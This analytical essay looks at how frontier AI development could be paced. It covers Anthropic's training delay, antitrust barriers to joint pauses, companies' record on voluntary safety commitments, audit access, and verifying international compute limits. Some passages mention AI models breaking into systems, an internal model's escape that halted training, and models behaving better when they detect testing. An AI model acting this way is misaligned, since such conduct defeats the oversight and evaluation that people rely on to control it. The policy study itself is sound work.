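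Outsiders can't easily tell how much of this was a sacrifice. Archimedes, one of StanislavKrym's readers, asked whether Anthropic had finished one round of pretraining and would spend the six weeks refining those models, as it would have done anyway. RogerDearnaley separately pointed out that Anthropic was also making other sacrifices, such as moving many researchers to safety work. This seems right, and it makes it less likely that the delay was purely for show, but it doesn't show when the run would otherwise have started.

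Rivals did not obviously slow down in response. A day before the announcement, Google DeepMind had attributed the latest improvement in its Gemini models to AI's contribution to its own development. A few hours after Amodei's essay appeared, Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, published one proposing shared safety standards and evolving limits on how intelligent AI systems may become. Those proposals might matter a great deal later, but Lotz mentions no new delay at OpenAI.

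### How much time a six-week delay buys

The AI Futures Project, Kokotajlo's forecasting group, put Anthropic's six-week delay into its model of AI progress. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, reported that in the model, the delay postponed dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days, or about 5% to 7% of its length. Lifland thinks the model slightly underestimates the effect.

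The figure is small because Anthropic delayed a training run but did not stop its research. Its staff can keep testing ideas on smaller models and improving their methods, so the January run should start from a better design than the November run would have, and this should make up for most of the delay.

The forecasters expect the 14-day waiting period to cause a longer delay if Anthropic keeps to it while AI is taking over AI research, because each new AI model then has to wait before it can help build the next one. In their model, this delays the full automation of AI research by about two weeks and the automation of nearly all white-collar work by about four. Amodei wants Congress to require every company to wait 60 to 90 days. The forecasters estimate that this would delay the first milestone by about two months and the second by three and a half to five months, assuming that the requirement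 started in January 2027 and applied to every small improvement.

These are medians from a model with very wide ranges, built by people who want a much longer slowdown. I would not rely on the difference between two days and five. The comparison between the measures is probably more reliable, and it suggests that restricting how companies use their models in research slows progress more than postponing a single run.

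The estimate also bears on how much Anthropic gave up. Amodei wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) that the company had often sacrificed revenue or a substantial part of its lead for its mission, and he called the six-week delay very substantial in so close a race. But if the delay sets back Anthropic's capabilities by only a few days, the company loses only a few days of its technical lead. It would lose six weeks only if the delay slowed it by much more than the forecasters think. The delay could be worthwhile even if the setback is only a few days, since better security before the run protects the model from thieves.

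### Is restraint spreading, or does it happen only when it is cheap?

The hopeful reading is that companies are learning to hold back. OpenAI stopped after two failures, and Anthropic later delayed a model without having had a failure. Amodei describes how good habits can spread through what he calls the Race to the Top. When recruits choose Anthropic because of a responsible practice, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down, which then take more interest in it. Anthropic committed to letting independent evaluators work inside the company with access like an employee's, and a White House accord has since advocated similar steps for the whole industry.

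However, companies give up little by copying practices like these. Evaluators take up little of a developer's time, and if a practice attracts good researchers, that partly makes up for the burden. A long pause would probably drive some researchers away, so companies wouldn't copy it to help with recruitment.

The sceptical reading fits the Responsible Scaling Policy better. Anthropic kept the third-level safeguards, which it could manage, and rewrote the policy before the higher levels became binding. All the stoppages of 2026 were short compared with the gap between the leading developers, which is a matter of months. Anthropic was also unusually able to afford a delay. *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (Ortutay, 2026) notes that the company had gone public on 19 November after raising $81 billion in the largest initial public offering on record.

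At least one AI company has held back when it was expensive and a rival did not do the same. Anthropic had a working chatbot in the summer of 2022 but held it back, partly for fear of setting off a race, as Time reported in a 2024 profile. OpenAI released ChatGPT that November and took most of the market. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, judges that Anthropic sometimes does the right thing even when it hurts the company in the near term, and sometimes doesn't, which seems fair.

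RogerDearnaley's comment suggests why a company might accept short delays and refuse long ones. Suppose a company thinks things have an 80% chance of going well if it builds powerful AI first, and a 60% chance if a rival does. With an even chance of being first, it puts the overall odds at 70%. If a six-week delay lowers its chance of being first to 45%, it breaks even if the extra care raises the odds of things going well when it is first from 80% to a little over 82%. Leaving the race would lower the overall odds to 60%. Like government B, the company trusts itself more than its rivals, so it will accept delays for safety only up to the point where it expects to lose the race.

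January 2027 will be a better test than any so far of whether an AI company will hold back when its rivals might not. If Anthropic's safeguards aren't ready and a competitor has just released a stronger model, Anthropic would lose ground to its rivals as well as time by extending the delay. The company has also set itself a deadline of 15 January for a policy framework on the pace of AI development, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Plans AI Development Pace Framework by Jan. 15, 2027* (2026).

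### May competitors agree to pause?

Each of these companies acted separately. A joint pause would address their fear of falling behind, but it might be illegal in the United States. Section 1 of the Sherman Act of 1890 forbids agreements that unreasonably restrain trade. Courts condemn some agreements between competitors almost automatically, including most deals to fix prices or limit output. They judge others under the "rule of reason", weighing the harm to competition against the benefits to it.

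An agreement to pause resembles a deal to limit output, since the companies would be agreeing to withhold better products from their customers. Companies that break US antitrust law risk fines of up to $100 million, and anyone they harm can sue for three times the damage. Executives can go to prison for up to ten years, though prosecutors normally reserve criminal charges for conduct such as secret price-fixing, and a public safety agreement would be an unusual target.

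Safety is a poor defence against an antitrust charge. In *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978), a society of engineers had forbidden its members to compete on price, arguing that cheap bids would lead to dangerous buildings. The Supreme Court refused to consider whether this was true. It held that Congress had decided in favour of competition, so defendants could not argue that competition itself was harmful. AI developers who told a judge that racing was too dangerous would be making much the same argument.

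The government has also objected to competitors slowing down research together. In 1969 the Justice Department sued the main American carmakers for conspiring to delay pollution controls, and they settled. An AI pause would delay a dangerous technology rather than one that protects the public. A court might consider that difference, but the 1978 decision gives it little room to do so.

A company may still legally pause on its own, even if it expects its rivals to follow, as long as they haven't agreed to pause together. Companies may also lobby together for a law that slows everyone down, because the courts protect petitions to the government. A public offer to pause if others do is riskier legally, since the Federal Trade Commission has treated invitations to collude as violations even when nobody accepted. Agreements on common safety tests carry much less legal risk than agreements on speed,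 because they leave each company free to compete.

There are several proposed ways round the problem:

- **An outside auditor.** In one version of the scheme in *Coordinated Pausing*, a single auditor tests several developers' models, and all of them pause if any model fails. This keeps rivals from swapping commercial secrets, but they would still have agreed to pause.
- **A business review letter.** Companies can describe a plan to the Justice Department and ask whether it would sue. A favourable letter would reassure them, but it doesn't bind private plaintiffs, and the department can change its mind.
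- **The Defense Production Act.** This law lets the government sponsor voluntary agreements between companies and gives those taking part a defence against antitrust claims. Officials used it for medical supplies during the COVID-19 pandemic. They would have to argue that it also covers an agreement to produce less.
- **A new law.** Congress could exempt safety agreements or impose the pause itself. Amodei favours something like the second, with the government blocking models that reach certain capabilities without matching improvements in safety.

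A law would be the most secure of these options, because companies that obey a legal limit have not conspired to create it. It would also bind rivals who never wanted to pause. But companies would have to wait for Congress, and the appeal of voluntary restraint was that they could act sooner.

It is hard to tell how much antitrust law deters the companies from pausing, since a company that didn't want to pause could use it as an excuse. Asking the Justice Department for a letter would take little effort. The legal obstacle would look real if several developers asked and the department refused, but if none asked, it would be reasonable to suspect that they had other reasons for not pausing.

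## Have companies kept their safety promises, and can outsiders tell?

Competition law allows AI companies to promise governments that they will test their models, protect them from theft and report problems. Many made such promises at the White House in 2023 and at a summit in Seoul in 2024, and six companies signed a new accord with President Trump in September 2026. Most of these promises require little restraint, but they are an early test of the third premise. If outsiders can't tell whether a company has tested a model properly, they will struggle even more to tell whether it secretly kept training during a pause.

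### Precision, evidence and consequences

A promise constrains a company only if it is precise enough to break, outsiders can tell whether the company broke it, and breaking it has consequences. The commitments companies made in 2023 included both a vague one to "protecting children" and a more specific one "to include AI systems in their existing bug bounty programs", which pay outsiders for reporting security flaws.

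| | Protecting children | Bug bounties for AI systems |
|---|---|---|
| Can a company break the promise? | Hardly, since almost any helpful step counts | Yes, if it has a programme that leaves AI systems out |
| Can outsiders tell? | They can see single steps, but not whether these are enough | Usually, because researchers need to know what earns a reward |
| Does anything follow? | The commitments set no penalty | The commitments set no penalty |

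*Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) scored both promises. It gave Meta the point for protecting children because Meta works with two child-protection organisations, although it noted that encryption on Meta's platforms prevents the detection of child sexual exploitation. Salesforce said it had kept the promise on bounties, but got no point because it did not specify that its programme covered AI systems. Salesforce could settle the matter by stating on its website whether the programme covers them, but Meta could not show that it had protected children enough just by saying so.

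Outsiders can't check some promises, even precise ones. In July 2023 OpenAI pledged that over the next four years it would devote a fifth of the compute it had already secured to research on controlling superhuman AI. The company's internal records would have shown whether it was keeping this pledge, but outsiders didn't have them. In May 2024 OpenAI dissolved the team responsible for the research. Fortune, citing unnamed sources, reported that the team had never received close to that share of compute, but OpenAI faced no penalty.

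### What the 2023 scores measure

Sixteen companies signed the 2023 commitments, seven of them in July 2023 and the last, Apple, a year later. Wang and colleagues split the eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators. Two researchers separately scored each company on each indicator. They agreed on 76% of the 480 scores, and the whole group settled the rest. The researchers used only evidence that the companies themselves had published by the end of 2024, so leaks and newspaper reports did not affect the scores.

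OpenAI scored highest, at 83%, and Apple lowest, at 13%. The average was 53%. The study included five of the six companies that signed Trump's accord in 2026. The sixth, Musk's xAI, had not signed in 2023.

| | Overall | Attacking its own models to find flaws | Protecting model weights | Rewarding outside reports of flaws | Public reporting |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 83% | 100% | 67% | 100% | 71% |
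| Anthropic | 80% | 100% | 67% | 100% | 100% |
| Google | 77% | 67% | 33% | 50% | 86% |
| Meta | 67% | 67% | 0% | 50% | 71% |
| Nvidia | 50% | 67% | 0% | 0% | 86% |
| Average of all 16 | 53% | 35% | 17% or 23% | 34% | 64% |

Companies did worst at protecting model weights, the numbers a model learns in training. A thief who copied them would have the whole model. Palantir's score on this commitment is 0% in the paper's text and 100% in its table, so the paper gives two averages. Companies also did badly at rewarding outsiders who report flaws. Only OpenAI and Anthropic showed that they shared non-public information with the government.

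The overall average slightly overstates how well companies did. They scored 92% on the four indicators for marking AI-made sound and pictures, but half of them got full marks only because they made no models that produce either. Without those indicators, the average would be about 47%.

A bigger limit is that the study measures disclosure, though only one of the eight commitments required companies to publish anything about their models. A company that protects its model weights well but says nothing about it scores zero, and a company can get full marks for a policy it publishes but doesn't follow. Companies can also have good reasons to keep security details secret. Wang and colleagues reply that at least one company met every indicator on weights, so the others could probably disclose more without making theft easier.

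The scores also cannot show that the promises changed anything. The first seven companies to sign averaged 69% and the next eight averaged 45%. Wang and colleagues suspect that the first group scored higher because its ordinary business already fit the commitments better.

OpenAI got full marks for attacking its own models to find flaws. According to Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, the New York Times reported in September 2026 that OpenAI's executives had dismissed safety concerns that staff raised months before the summer's break-ins. The score covers an earlier period, so it doesn't contradict the report. But a score based on published documents couldn't have shown how executives would treat a warning.

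### Seoul and the AI Safety Index

At the Seoul summit in May 2024, sixteen companies, including xAI, Samsung and China's Zhipu AI, agreed to publish a framework for severe risks before the next summit, held in Paris in February 2025. Four more companies joined later. Each agreed to define the point at which a risk becomes intolerable, and not to develop or deploy a model at all if it couldn't keep the risk below that point. On paper this is a promise to stop, which the 2023 commitments did not contain, but each company sets its own threshold.

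Signers have a mixed record on the commitment that had a deadline, which was to publish a safety framework by the Paris summit. METR, a research organisation that tests AI models, counted twelve companies with published frameworks in 2025, all of them among the twenty signers. xAI had only a draft ready for Paris, promised a finished version within three months and took six. Neither xAI nor the eight signers missing from METR's count faced any penalty under the commitments.

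People can disagree about whether a company has kept even a simple promise to publish. Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro in March 2025 and published the document describing its safety tests about three weeks later. Sixty British parliamentarians accused the company of breaking its Seoul promise, but Google had called the first release experimental. The promise to stop is much harder to judge, because no signer has announced that one of its models crossed an intolerable threshold. In February 2026, Anthropic withdrew its own promise to pause, so I doubt that the Seoul version would stop a company in a close race.

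The Future of Life Institute, the non-profit that organised the 2023 letter calling for a six-month pause, publishes an AI Safety Index in which outside experts grade companies. In the December 2025 edition, Anthropic and OpenAI got a C+ and Google DeepMind got a C. The other five, Meta, xAI and three Chinese developers, got a D or slightly worse. None of the eight got higher than a D for its plans to keep control of AI that surpasses people.

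The index and the White House study both rank the same three developers above Meta. This agreement is weaker confirmation than it looks, because both rely heavily on what companies publish, although the institute also sends them a questionnaire. Meta scored 67% in the White House study but got a D in the index because Wang and colleagues asked whether a company had taken a step at all, while the institute's experts judged whether its steps were good enough.

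### The White House Accord

Trump and six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence on 29 September 2026, after a series of break-ins by AI models that summer. The companies were Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and the chipmaker Nvidia. Microsoft and Amazon attended but didn't sign, according to *‘This is a start’: Zuckerberg drafted the Trump AI accord* (Stan, 2026).

Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, sets out its four layers of control:

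1. The company monitors what its models can do and whether they behave as intended, during both training and deployment. It also ensures that they don't hack other systems.
2. An internal team checks that this monitoring works and that the company fixes the problems it finds.
3. An independent outside auditor or evaluator assesses the same controls.
4. An independent committee of the board receives reports from all of them and sees that the company acts.

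None of the layers limits how fast a company may advance. Basu summed up the terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves". Amodei, who signed the accord, told reporters it was only "a start", while Trump called it morally binding. TechSpot's *Trump unveils voluntary AI safety pact, backs more data centers* (2026) found no mention of consequences for a company that breaks the accord, and noted that companies can apparently choose their own evaluators and keep the findings private.

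The accord had no dates until 3 December, when the companies and the administration's AI task force agreed on some. *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (Stan, 2026) lists them. The dates make parts of the accord specific enough that a company could clearly break them, though a report quoted in Political Wire's *Trump AI Task Force Sets First Safety Control Deadlines* (2026) still calls the accord nonbinding.

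| Deadline | Commitment | What remains open |
|---|---|---|
| 31 December 2026 | Form an internal team to monitor safety | The team's size and authority |
| 31 December 2026 | Hire an external auditor | Who qualifies, and when the audit must end |
| 31 December 2026 | Announce a roadmap and timeline for technical controls | How long the controls may take |
| 31 January 2027 | Have minimum internal standards for those controls | How high the minimum is |
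| 31 January 2027 | Aim to hold a board committee meeting on compliance | Whether the meeting has to happen |

In January, journalists can ask each company whether it has hired an auditor, whereas no one could check a promise to protect children so simply. But a company could truthfully answer yes after hiring a friendly firm for a week's work.

Companies can still be sued over what their models do. Duball's *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* describes a class action against OpenAI over the Hugging Face breach. But the plaintiffs rely on a computer-access law, so they could have sued even if OpenAI had never promised anything.

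### What an auditor can and cannot see

How much an auditor can learn depends on the access the company grants. An auditor who only reads policies can check whether the company has planned the right controls. One who can also query a model, as a customer does, can see how it behaves with its filters on. To find out whether the controls work, the auditor needs logs, staff interviews and access to the model without its filters. Before the Hugging Face breach, for example, an auditor with a list of controls could have confirmed that OpenAI had software for monitoring its models' reasoning, but would have had to check which tests the software covered to discover that it didn't cover them all.

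Even a well-placed auditor sees only a sample of the company's work over a limited period. A model may behave better when it detects that it is being tested, and the company may change the model after the audit. Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, adds that if the agreed scope excludes major risks, customers may mistake a favourable report for a broader endorsement.

The largest gap concerns models that a company uses internally before releasing them, or never releases. The 2023 commitments covered outside testing of major public releases. In June 2026, Trump signed an order asking companies to let the government test their most powerful models up to 30 days before release, according to Michigan Public's *Trump signs AI safety order seeking voluntary review of new models* (2026). Suppose a developer finishes a model on 1 January, uses it for AI research and releases it on 1 July. A government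 tester who gets access 30 days before release would first see the model after five months of use, and would never see it if the company didn't plan to release it.

This matters for pacing because AI systems that speed up AI research do so inside the company. It also matters for accidents, since the model whose escape led OpenAI to stop training in September was internal. The accord improves on the earlier promises here because its first layer covers training as well as deployment. But neither its four layers nor the December deadlines specify when the auditor must get access to a new model or require the company to list every model it has. Evaluators with access like an employee's, which Anthropic has promised, would be more likely to notice an unlisted model. They could also check the list against records of how the company used its compute.

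Auditors also need a reason to report what they see. Desai points out that the accord doesn't define who may conduct an assessment, what independence requires or how to handle conflicts of interest, such as an auditor that helped design the controls it inspects. Her firm sells AI audits, so she would benefit from strict rules about who may do them, but the problem is real. Federal News Network's *I audit tech companies for a living* (2026), also by someone in the trade, warns that auditors who don't do the work properly can undercut those who do.

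An experiment in India suggests that auditors report more accurately when the companies they audit don't choose or pay them. Factories in the state of Gujarat hired their own pollution auditors. The economist Esther Duflo and colleagues (2013) arranged for some factories to get a randomly assigned auditor instead, with a fixed fee from a central fund and spot checks on the readings. These auditors were 80% less likely to report falsely that a factory met the limit, and the factories then polluted less. Spot checks would be harder for AI, because two competent testers may honestly disagree about what a model could do, whereas a second inspector can measure a chimney's smoke again.

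Government testers don't depend on the company for their fee, but they answer to other officials. PBS News' *AP sources* (2026) reports that officials at the US government's AI testing centre, an independent division of the Commerce Department, were recently asked to report informally to a White House office. Nolan's *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private* (2026) reports that the administration has also kept its rulebook for frontier models private. Outsiders who learn that a model passed therefore don't know what requirements it met.

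### When promises become law

Defenders of voluntary promises reply that companies use them to try out a practice, governments learn what works, and legislators then make it compulsory. The accord itself says that it may eventually make sense to codify the measures.

Voluntary safety standards have become binding rules for other technologies. In 2018 the British government published a voluntary code with 13 guidelines for makers of internet-connected devices, such as cameras and baby monitors. It later made three of them binding, with some of the wording still recognisable. Makers may not use universal default passwords, and they must publish a contact point for reporting security flaws and state how long they will supply security updates. The rules took effect in April 2024, with fines of up to £10 million or 4% of worldwide revenue.

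California requires large AI developers to follow the safety frameworks they publish, and can fine them if they don't. The risk of a fine gives developers a reason to promise less, and they may rewrite their frameworks as long as they explain why.

A voluntary promise can also take the place of a law. In 2023 the companies said they intended to keep their commitments until regulations covered the same issues, and more than three years later Congress is still deadlocked. Duball describes the accord as a stopgap for federal legislation that Trump continues to oppose. Trump's adviser David Sacks welcomed it as proof that the companies were "accepting responsibility".

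Britain took five and a half years to turn its guidelines into law, and the law covered only three of the 13. Those three are easy to check. For example, anyone can see whether a camera comes with a standard password. If AI law develops in the same way, duties to hire auditors and publish reports will probably become binding well before the Seoul promise to stop at an intolerable risk, a threshold each company still defines for itself.

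## Could rival states verify limits on AI development?

An auditor can enter an American AI company because a contract or a law lets her in. American and Chinese officials have no such right to enter data centres in each other's countries. If the two governments agreed to limit AI, each would have to admit the other's inspectors or rely on spies and satellites. Each would also have to detect cheating early enough to respond.

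Most proposals would limit compute, because chips are easier to detect than new training methods. A method can be emailed, but the chips needed to use it come from a few factories, fill buildings and draw a lot of electricity. A typical rule would ban any training run that uses more than a fixed number of arithmetic operations (FLOP), such as 10²⁶.

### How inspectors could check a limit

In *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025) write that inspectors must confirm both that each side uses its declared chips as it says and that it has no undeclared ones. They describe six largely independent ways of doing this, three based on hardware and three on people. Scher and Thiergart (2024) cover much of the same material in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* and estimate which mechanisms are ready to use.

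| Method | What it could reveal | Readiness |
|---|---|---|
| Visits to data centres | How many chips are there, and whether any leave | Usable now, if states admit inspectors |
| Location reports from chips | Roughly where each chip is | Needs chips that resist tampering better |
| Activity logs inside chips | What each chip computed | Unsolved problems; states might have to replace old chips |
| Taps on the cables between chips | Whether the traffic fits the declared work | Needs development; could fit existing chips |
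| Power sensors and reruns of declared work | Whether declared work accounts for all the chips' activity | Needs development and a data centre both sides trust |
| Satellites | Large data centres | In use; doubtful for small sites |
| Whistleblowers and staff interviews | Hidden sites and false records | Could start soon; effectiveness unclear |
| National intelligence | The same, without the other side's consent | In use; hard to show to third parties |

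In the simplest method, which could start at once, inspectors would visit declared data centres, count the chips and install cameras to make sure that none left. New chips could instead report their own location by answering signals from servers around the world. No signal travels faster than light, so a chip that replies within a thousandth of a second must be within 150 kilometres of the server. But each chip would identify itself with a secret key, and a government that extracted the key could make another device answer in its place from a different location.

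A chip's location doesn't reveal what it is computing. Suppose a developer declares that it spent a month training a small medical model. It would have saved snapshots of the model along the way. Inspectors could pick random stretches of the training between snapshots, rerun each from its starting snapshot with the declared data, and check whether the result matched the next snapshot. If a tenth of the stretches were false, rerunning 20 of them would have an 88% chance of exposing at least one. The inspectors would then subtract the confirmed work from what the chips could have done that month, and check that the remaining capacity was too small for a forbidden run.

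Even a small error in this accounting could hide a large training run. Dean and Larsen (2026), in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, propose a similar scheme for companies. They consider their basic version too easy to cheat, but argue that extra measures could limit the error to about 6%. For a developer with a million chips, that is 60,000 chips, enough to finish a run of 10²⁶ operations in about seven weeks. Reruns also require a data centre that both governments trust not to leak the developer's code, and Baker and colleagues list this among the things still to be built.

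A cruder method would restrict the connections between groups of chips. In one example from Scher and Thiergart, 128 chips have fast links to one another but a very slow link to the outside. The slow link can carry a model's answers to its users, but not the much larger volume of data that many groups would have to exchange to train a model together. Inspectors would need physical access to the chips, but they wouldn't have to read any code.

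Whistleblower programmes and interviews need the least new technology, and arms inspectors have used both before. How well they work depends on how many people know about a violation and how loyal those people are. An engineer who tells foreigners about a secret state project may risk a treason charge, so a government that kept the project small and chose its staff carefully might hide it for a long time.

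Baker and colleagues think that states could eventually become confident in all six approaches, but that cheaters could probably get round the hardware-based ones until researchers make substantial progress. Scher and Thiergart say that the vast majority of the methods they studied need years of development, but they remain hopeful because physical access can often substitute for missing technology. This seems right, but two governments wanting an agreement next year would then have to accept large numbers of foreign inspectors in their most valuable buildings.

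### Escape, new chips and hidden chips

A state could cheat by misusing chips that inspectors already monitor, diverting new chips before inspectors register them, or using chips it hid before the agreement began. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) examines all three and concludes that hidden chips are the hardest problem.

Some people think inspectors could keep monitored chips under control because every chip would be in a known building. If the inspectors couldn't tell what the chips were doing, they could have the power cut off.

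New chips are also fairly easy to follow because so few companies can make them. The Taiwanese company TSMC makes almost all advanced processors, three firms make the fast memory they need, and only the Dutch company ASML makes the most advanced machines for printing chips. If tracking failed, governments could halt production. But China also makes its own AI chips, so inspectors would need access to its factories. Koopmanschap and Barten assess whether the technology could work, but not how the United States and China would check each other's enforcement at home.

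Hidden chips are harder to verify because inspectors don't know where to start. The research group Epoch AI has used permits, company documents and satellite images to locate facilities housing 15% of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips. It looked only for large, visible sites, so a government could probably find many more. Epoch AI also traced 15.7 million chips to the companies that own them, but knowing who owns the chips isn't enough to locate them. It attributed about 1.1 million of the other 4.5 million to China and 3.4 million to small or unknown owners. Koopmanschap and Barten expect that investigators could trace most of these too, leaving about a million unaccounted for.

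Satellites could find some data centres by their cooling equipment. A site with the computing power of 10,000 H100s (a widely used Nvidia chip) draws about 10 megawatts and needs large water-cooling plants, which look unusual on a building of only 2,000 square metres. A site with a tenth of that computing power can use the kind of air-cooled units found on hospitals and hotels. A hundred chips fit in a 12-metre shipping container that looks ordinary from outside. In the one study behind the 10-megawatt figure, image-recognition software found every larger data centre in the sample but missed all four smaller ones. Four is a tiny sample, and intelligence agencies may well do better.

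Electricity records have similar limits. The world has perhaps 335 to 1,325 data centres above 10 megawatts, few enough to check one by one, but 10,000 to 30,000 above 0.1 megawatts. All these estimates also assume that nobody is trying to hide. If a state did try, Koopmanschap and Barten don't think inspectors could rule out a secret site with 10,000 to 100,000 chips, though a site at the upper end would be difficult to conceal.

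If inspectors reliably tracked every new chip, they would have to account for hidden chips only once, when the agreement began. After that, the hidden stock couldn't grow, and it would shrink as chips wore out. But cheaters could still get more out of the chips they had, because training methods keep improving.

### Why the target keeps shrinking

In December 2026 Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, published figures suggesting that developers need fewer chips than outsiders had thought. According to the Chinese technology outlet 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), Anthropic trained most of the Claude models it released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, with less than 10²⁶ operations each. Kaplan wrote that better algorithms accounted for most of the recent gains in capability. He thought a developer might be able to stay at the frontier without exceeding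 10²⁶ operations in any single run.

This is a problem for several proposed treaties. Four of the proposals that Koopmanschap and Barten compared set an outright limit on training, one at 10²⁴ operations, one at 10²⁵ and two at 10²⁷. The two with the 10²⁷ limit would have banned none of the models that Kaplan described, although both would require a licence from 10²⁵ operations. Anthropic now wants regulators to use 10²⁵. Its co-founder Sam McCandlish said that a threshold of 10²⁶ alone had left the Hugging Face incident outside the rules, according to IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026).

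A lower threshold catches more models but requires inspectors to find smaller sites. An H100 can perform about 10¹⁵ operations a second, and developers typically get perhaps 40% of that in practice. On those assumptions, a secret training run would take this long:

| Operations needed | 100,000 chips | 10,000 chips | 1,000 chips |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10²⁶ | 29 days | 9½ months | 8 years |
| 10²⁵ | 3 days | 29 days | 9½ months |
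| 10²⁴ | 7 hours | 3 days | 29 days |

A state that needs 10²⁶ operations and wants to finish within a year must hide nearly 10,000 chips, about the number at which satellites can find them. If better methods cut the requirement to 10²⁵ operations, the state could finish in the same time with fewer than 1,000 chips, which satellites would probably miss.

Estimates of how soon that happens differ widely. Earlier research found that the compute needed to reach a given capability fell about threefold a year, so a tenfold drop would take 25 months. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) put the rate at about sixfold a year, which would shorten that to 15 months. MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025) looked at the models that reached each level with the least compute and found a 16- to 60-fold fall a year, which would shorten it to between seven and ten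 months. But all these rates come from years when companies were researching at full speed, and a pause that stopped capability research should slow them greatly.

In *backslashN's Shortform* on the forum LessWrong, backslashN (2026) called Kaplan's figures "really bad news" for agreements that rely on checking compute. The writer pointed to *Plan A*, the scenario by Kokotajlo's team, in which the two countries publish their algorithmic advances. That would be safe only if inspectors monitored every cluster able to use them. Vladimir Nesov replied that "most" Claude models may not include the strongest. He guessed that a model on the level of Anthropic's Fable 5.0 would need about 10²⁶ operations even with the newest methods. If so, a cheater today would need a site that satellites have a decent chance of finding.

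Developers also need compute for more than a single training run. Kaplan still called compute perhaps the most important resource for AI research, because developers use so much of it on experiments, producing artificial training data and reinforcement learning. A secret project that copied known methods might manage with a few thousand chips, but one that had to discover new methods would need many more. Inspectors would also have to count more kinds of work than they would have in the past. Epoch AI's *Three issues undermining compute based AI policies* estimates that pretraining made up 90% to 99% of training compute when the EU drafted its AI Act, and notes that later stages now contribute much more.

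Governments could limit what a model can do instead of the compute used to develop it. OpenAI's Pachocki has suggested that companies adopt common limits based partly on pretraining loss, a measure of how badly a model predicts text before its later training. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, welcomed the idea but saw drawbacks. OpenAI's o3 was more capable than GPT-4.5 despite having a higher loss, so a limit on loss would have stopped the weaker model first. Developers could also make their loss look worse with almost no effect on sales, since customers don't choose models by their loss. Kaplan would add tests of the finished model, but these would require a government to give its rival's inspectors access to its best model.

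### How long a state has to respond

Gan (2026), in *Agreements Have a Clock*, models how long a country would have to respond to a rival's secret programme. In the model, one country leads and the other is six months behind. Both pause capability research but continue safety research. If the follower secretly resumes, it needs 12 months to reach the level at which the leader stopped. This gives the leader a 12-month response window, in which it can restart and stay ahead if it learns of the breakout in time.

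The window shrinks even when both countries obey the pause. They continue to build data centres for their customers, and in the model their compute doubles every six months. A breakout in month 12 therefore starts from the same capability as one in month 0, but with four times the compute. This makes the follower's own research twice as fast, so the follower needs only 8.6 months to catch up.

Gan gives each outcome a value to see what this does to an agreement. Mutual restraint is worth 2.5 to each country, a race 1.0, and waiting while the other side advances 0.6. A breakout that nobody answers is worth 3.2 to the country that cheats. If the other side discovers the breakout in time, it restarts its own programme and both end up in the race. If the chance of this is p, cheating is worth 1.0p + 3.2(1 − p) on average. That equals the 2.5 from mutual restraint when p is about 32%, so a one-in-three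 chance of discovery in time is just enough to deter cheating.

Three independent methods that each had only a 12% chance of exposing a breakout within the year would together meet this threshold. But if the window is shorter, inspectors must work faster to have the same chance, and both countries must pay more for monitoring.

| Month of the pause | Response window (months) | Discoveries needed per month, on average | Value of the agreement after paying for monitoring |
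|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12.0 | 0.032 | 1.64 |
| 6 | 10.3 | 0.037 | 1.49 |
| 12 | 8.6 | 0.045 | 1.30 |
| 18 | 7.1 | 0.054 | 1.04 |
| 24 | 5.7 | 0.067 | 0.70 |

Monitoring reduces an agreement's value to each country by 27 times the monthly rate of discoveries. Before that reduction, an agreement is worth 1.5 more than a race, so neither country will accept a rate above 1.5/27, or about 0.056. That rate deters cheating as long as the window is at least 6.9 months, and the window shrinks to this length in month 18.9. After that, an agreement with enough monitoring to deter cheating is worth less to both countries than a race.

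| Change to the example | Months in which cooperation can last |
|---|---|
| None | 0 to 18.9 |
| Monitoring costs half as much | 0 to 31.8 |
| Monitoring costs twice as much | Never |
| The leader needs two months to restart | 0 to 10.9 |
| Compute doubles every three months | 0 to 10.9 |
| Both countries also verify equal safety research | 0 to 25.5 |
| The follower has as much compute as the leader | Never |
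| Risks of catastrophe taken from Gan's own model of AI development | 6.1 to 10.4 |

The example stops applying at 31.8 months, because the planned 36-month pause would then end before a breakout could succeed. *Plan A* has a five-year pause, so on these numbers it would need cheaper monitoring, slower growth in compute or some other help.

The dates depend heavily on inputs Gan chose for illustration. He sets the values of survival and strategic control without evidence to guide him, and takes the follower's 12 months from the AI Futures Project's judgement. He assumes inspectors never raise a false alarm, and that the leader, if it cheated, would also need 12 months to gain a decisive advantage. He also treats being overtaken during the pause as a decisive loss. Yet in his model of AI development, a leader that waited out the full 36 months would still be the first to build AI that surpasses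 human scientists in every field.

The results depend most on the assumed risks. In the main example, the chance of catastrophe is 10% with mutual restraint and 40% in a race, while in Gan's own model of AI development it is about 2% and 80%. When a race is that dangerous, the leader would rather keep waiting than respond to a rival's breakout, so its threat to restart isn't believable. The threat becomes believable after six months, when safety research has made a race less dangerous, but cooperation then lasts only about four more months.

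Deterring a breakout also takes much less monitoring than reliably catching one in time. With only the minimum monitoring needed for deterrence, a country that cheated anyway would succeed 68% of the time. Raising the chance of timely discovery from 32% to 90% would take six times as much monitoring. That would cost each country 5.2 at the start of the pause, for an agreement worth 1.5. Governments that feared an irrational or badly informed rival would probably want a chance of discovery close to 90%.

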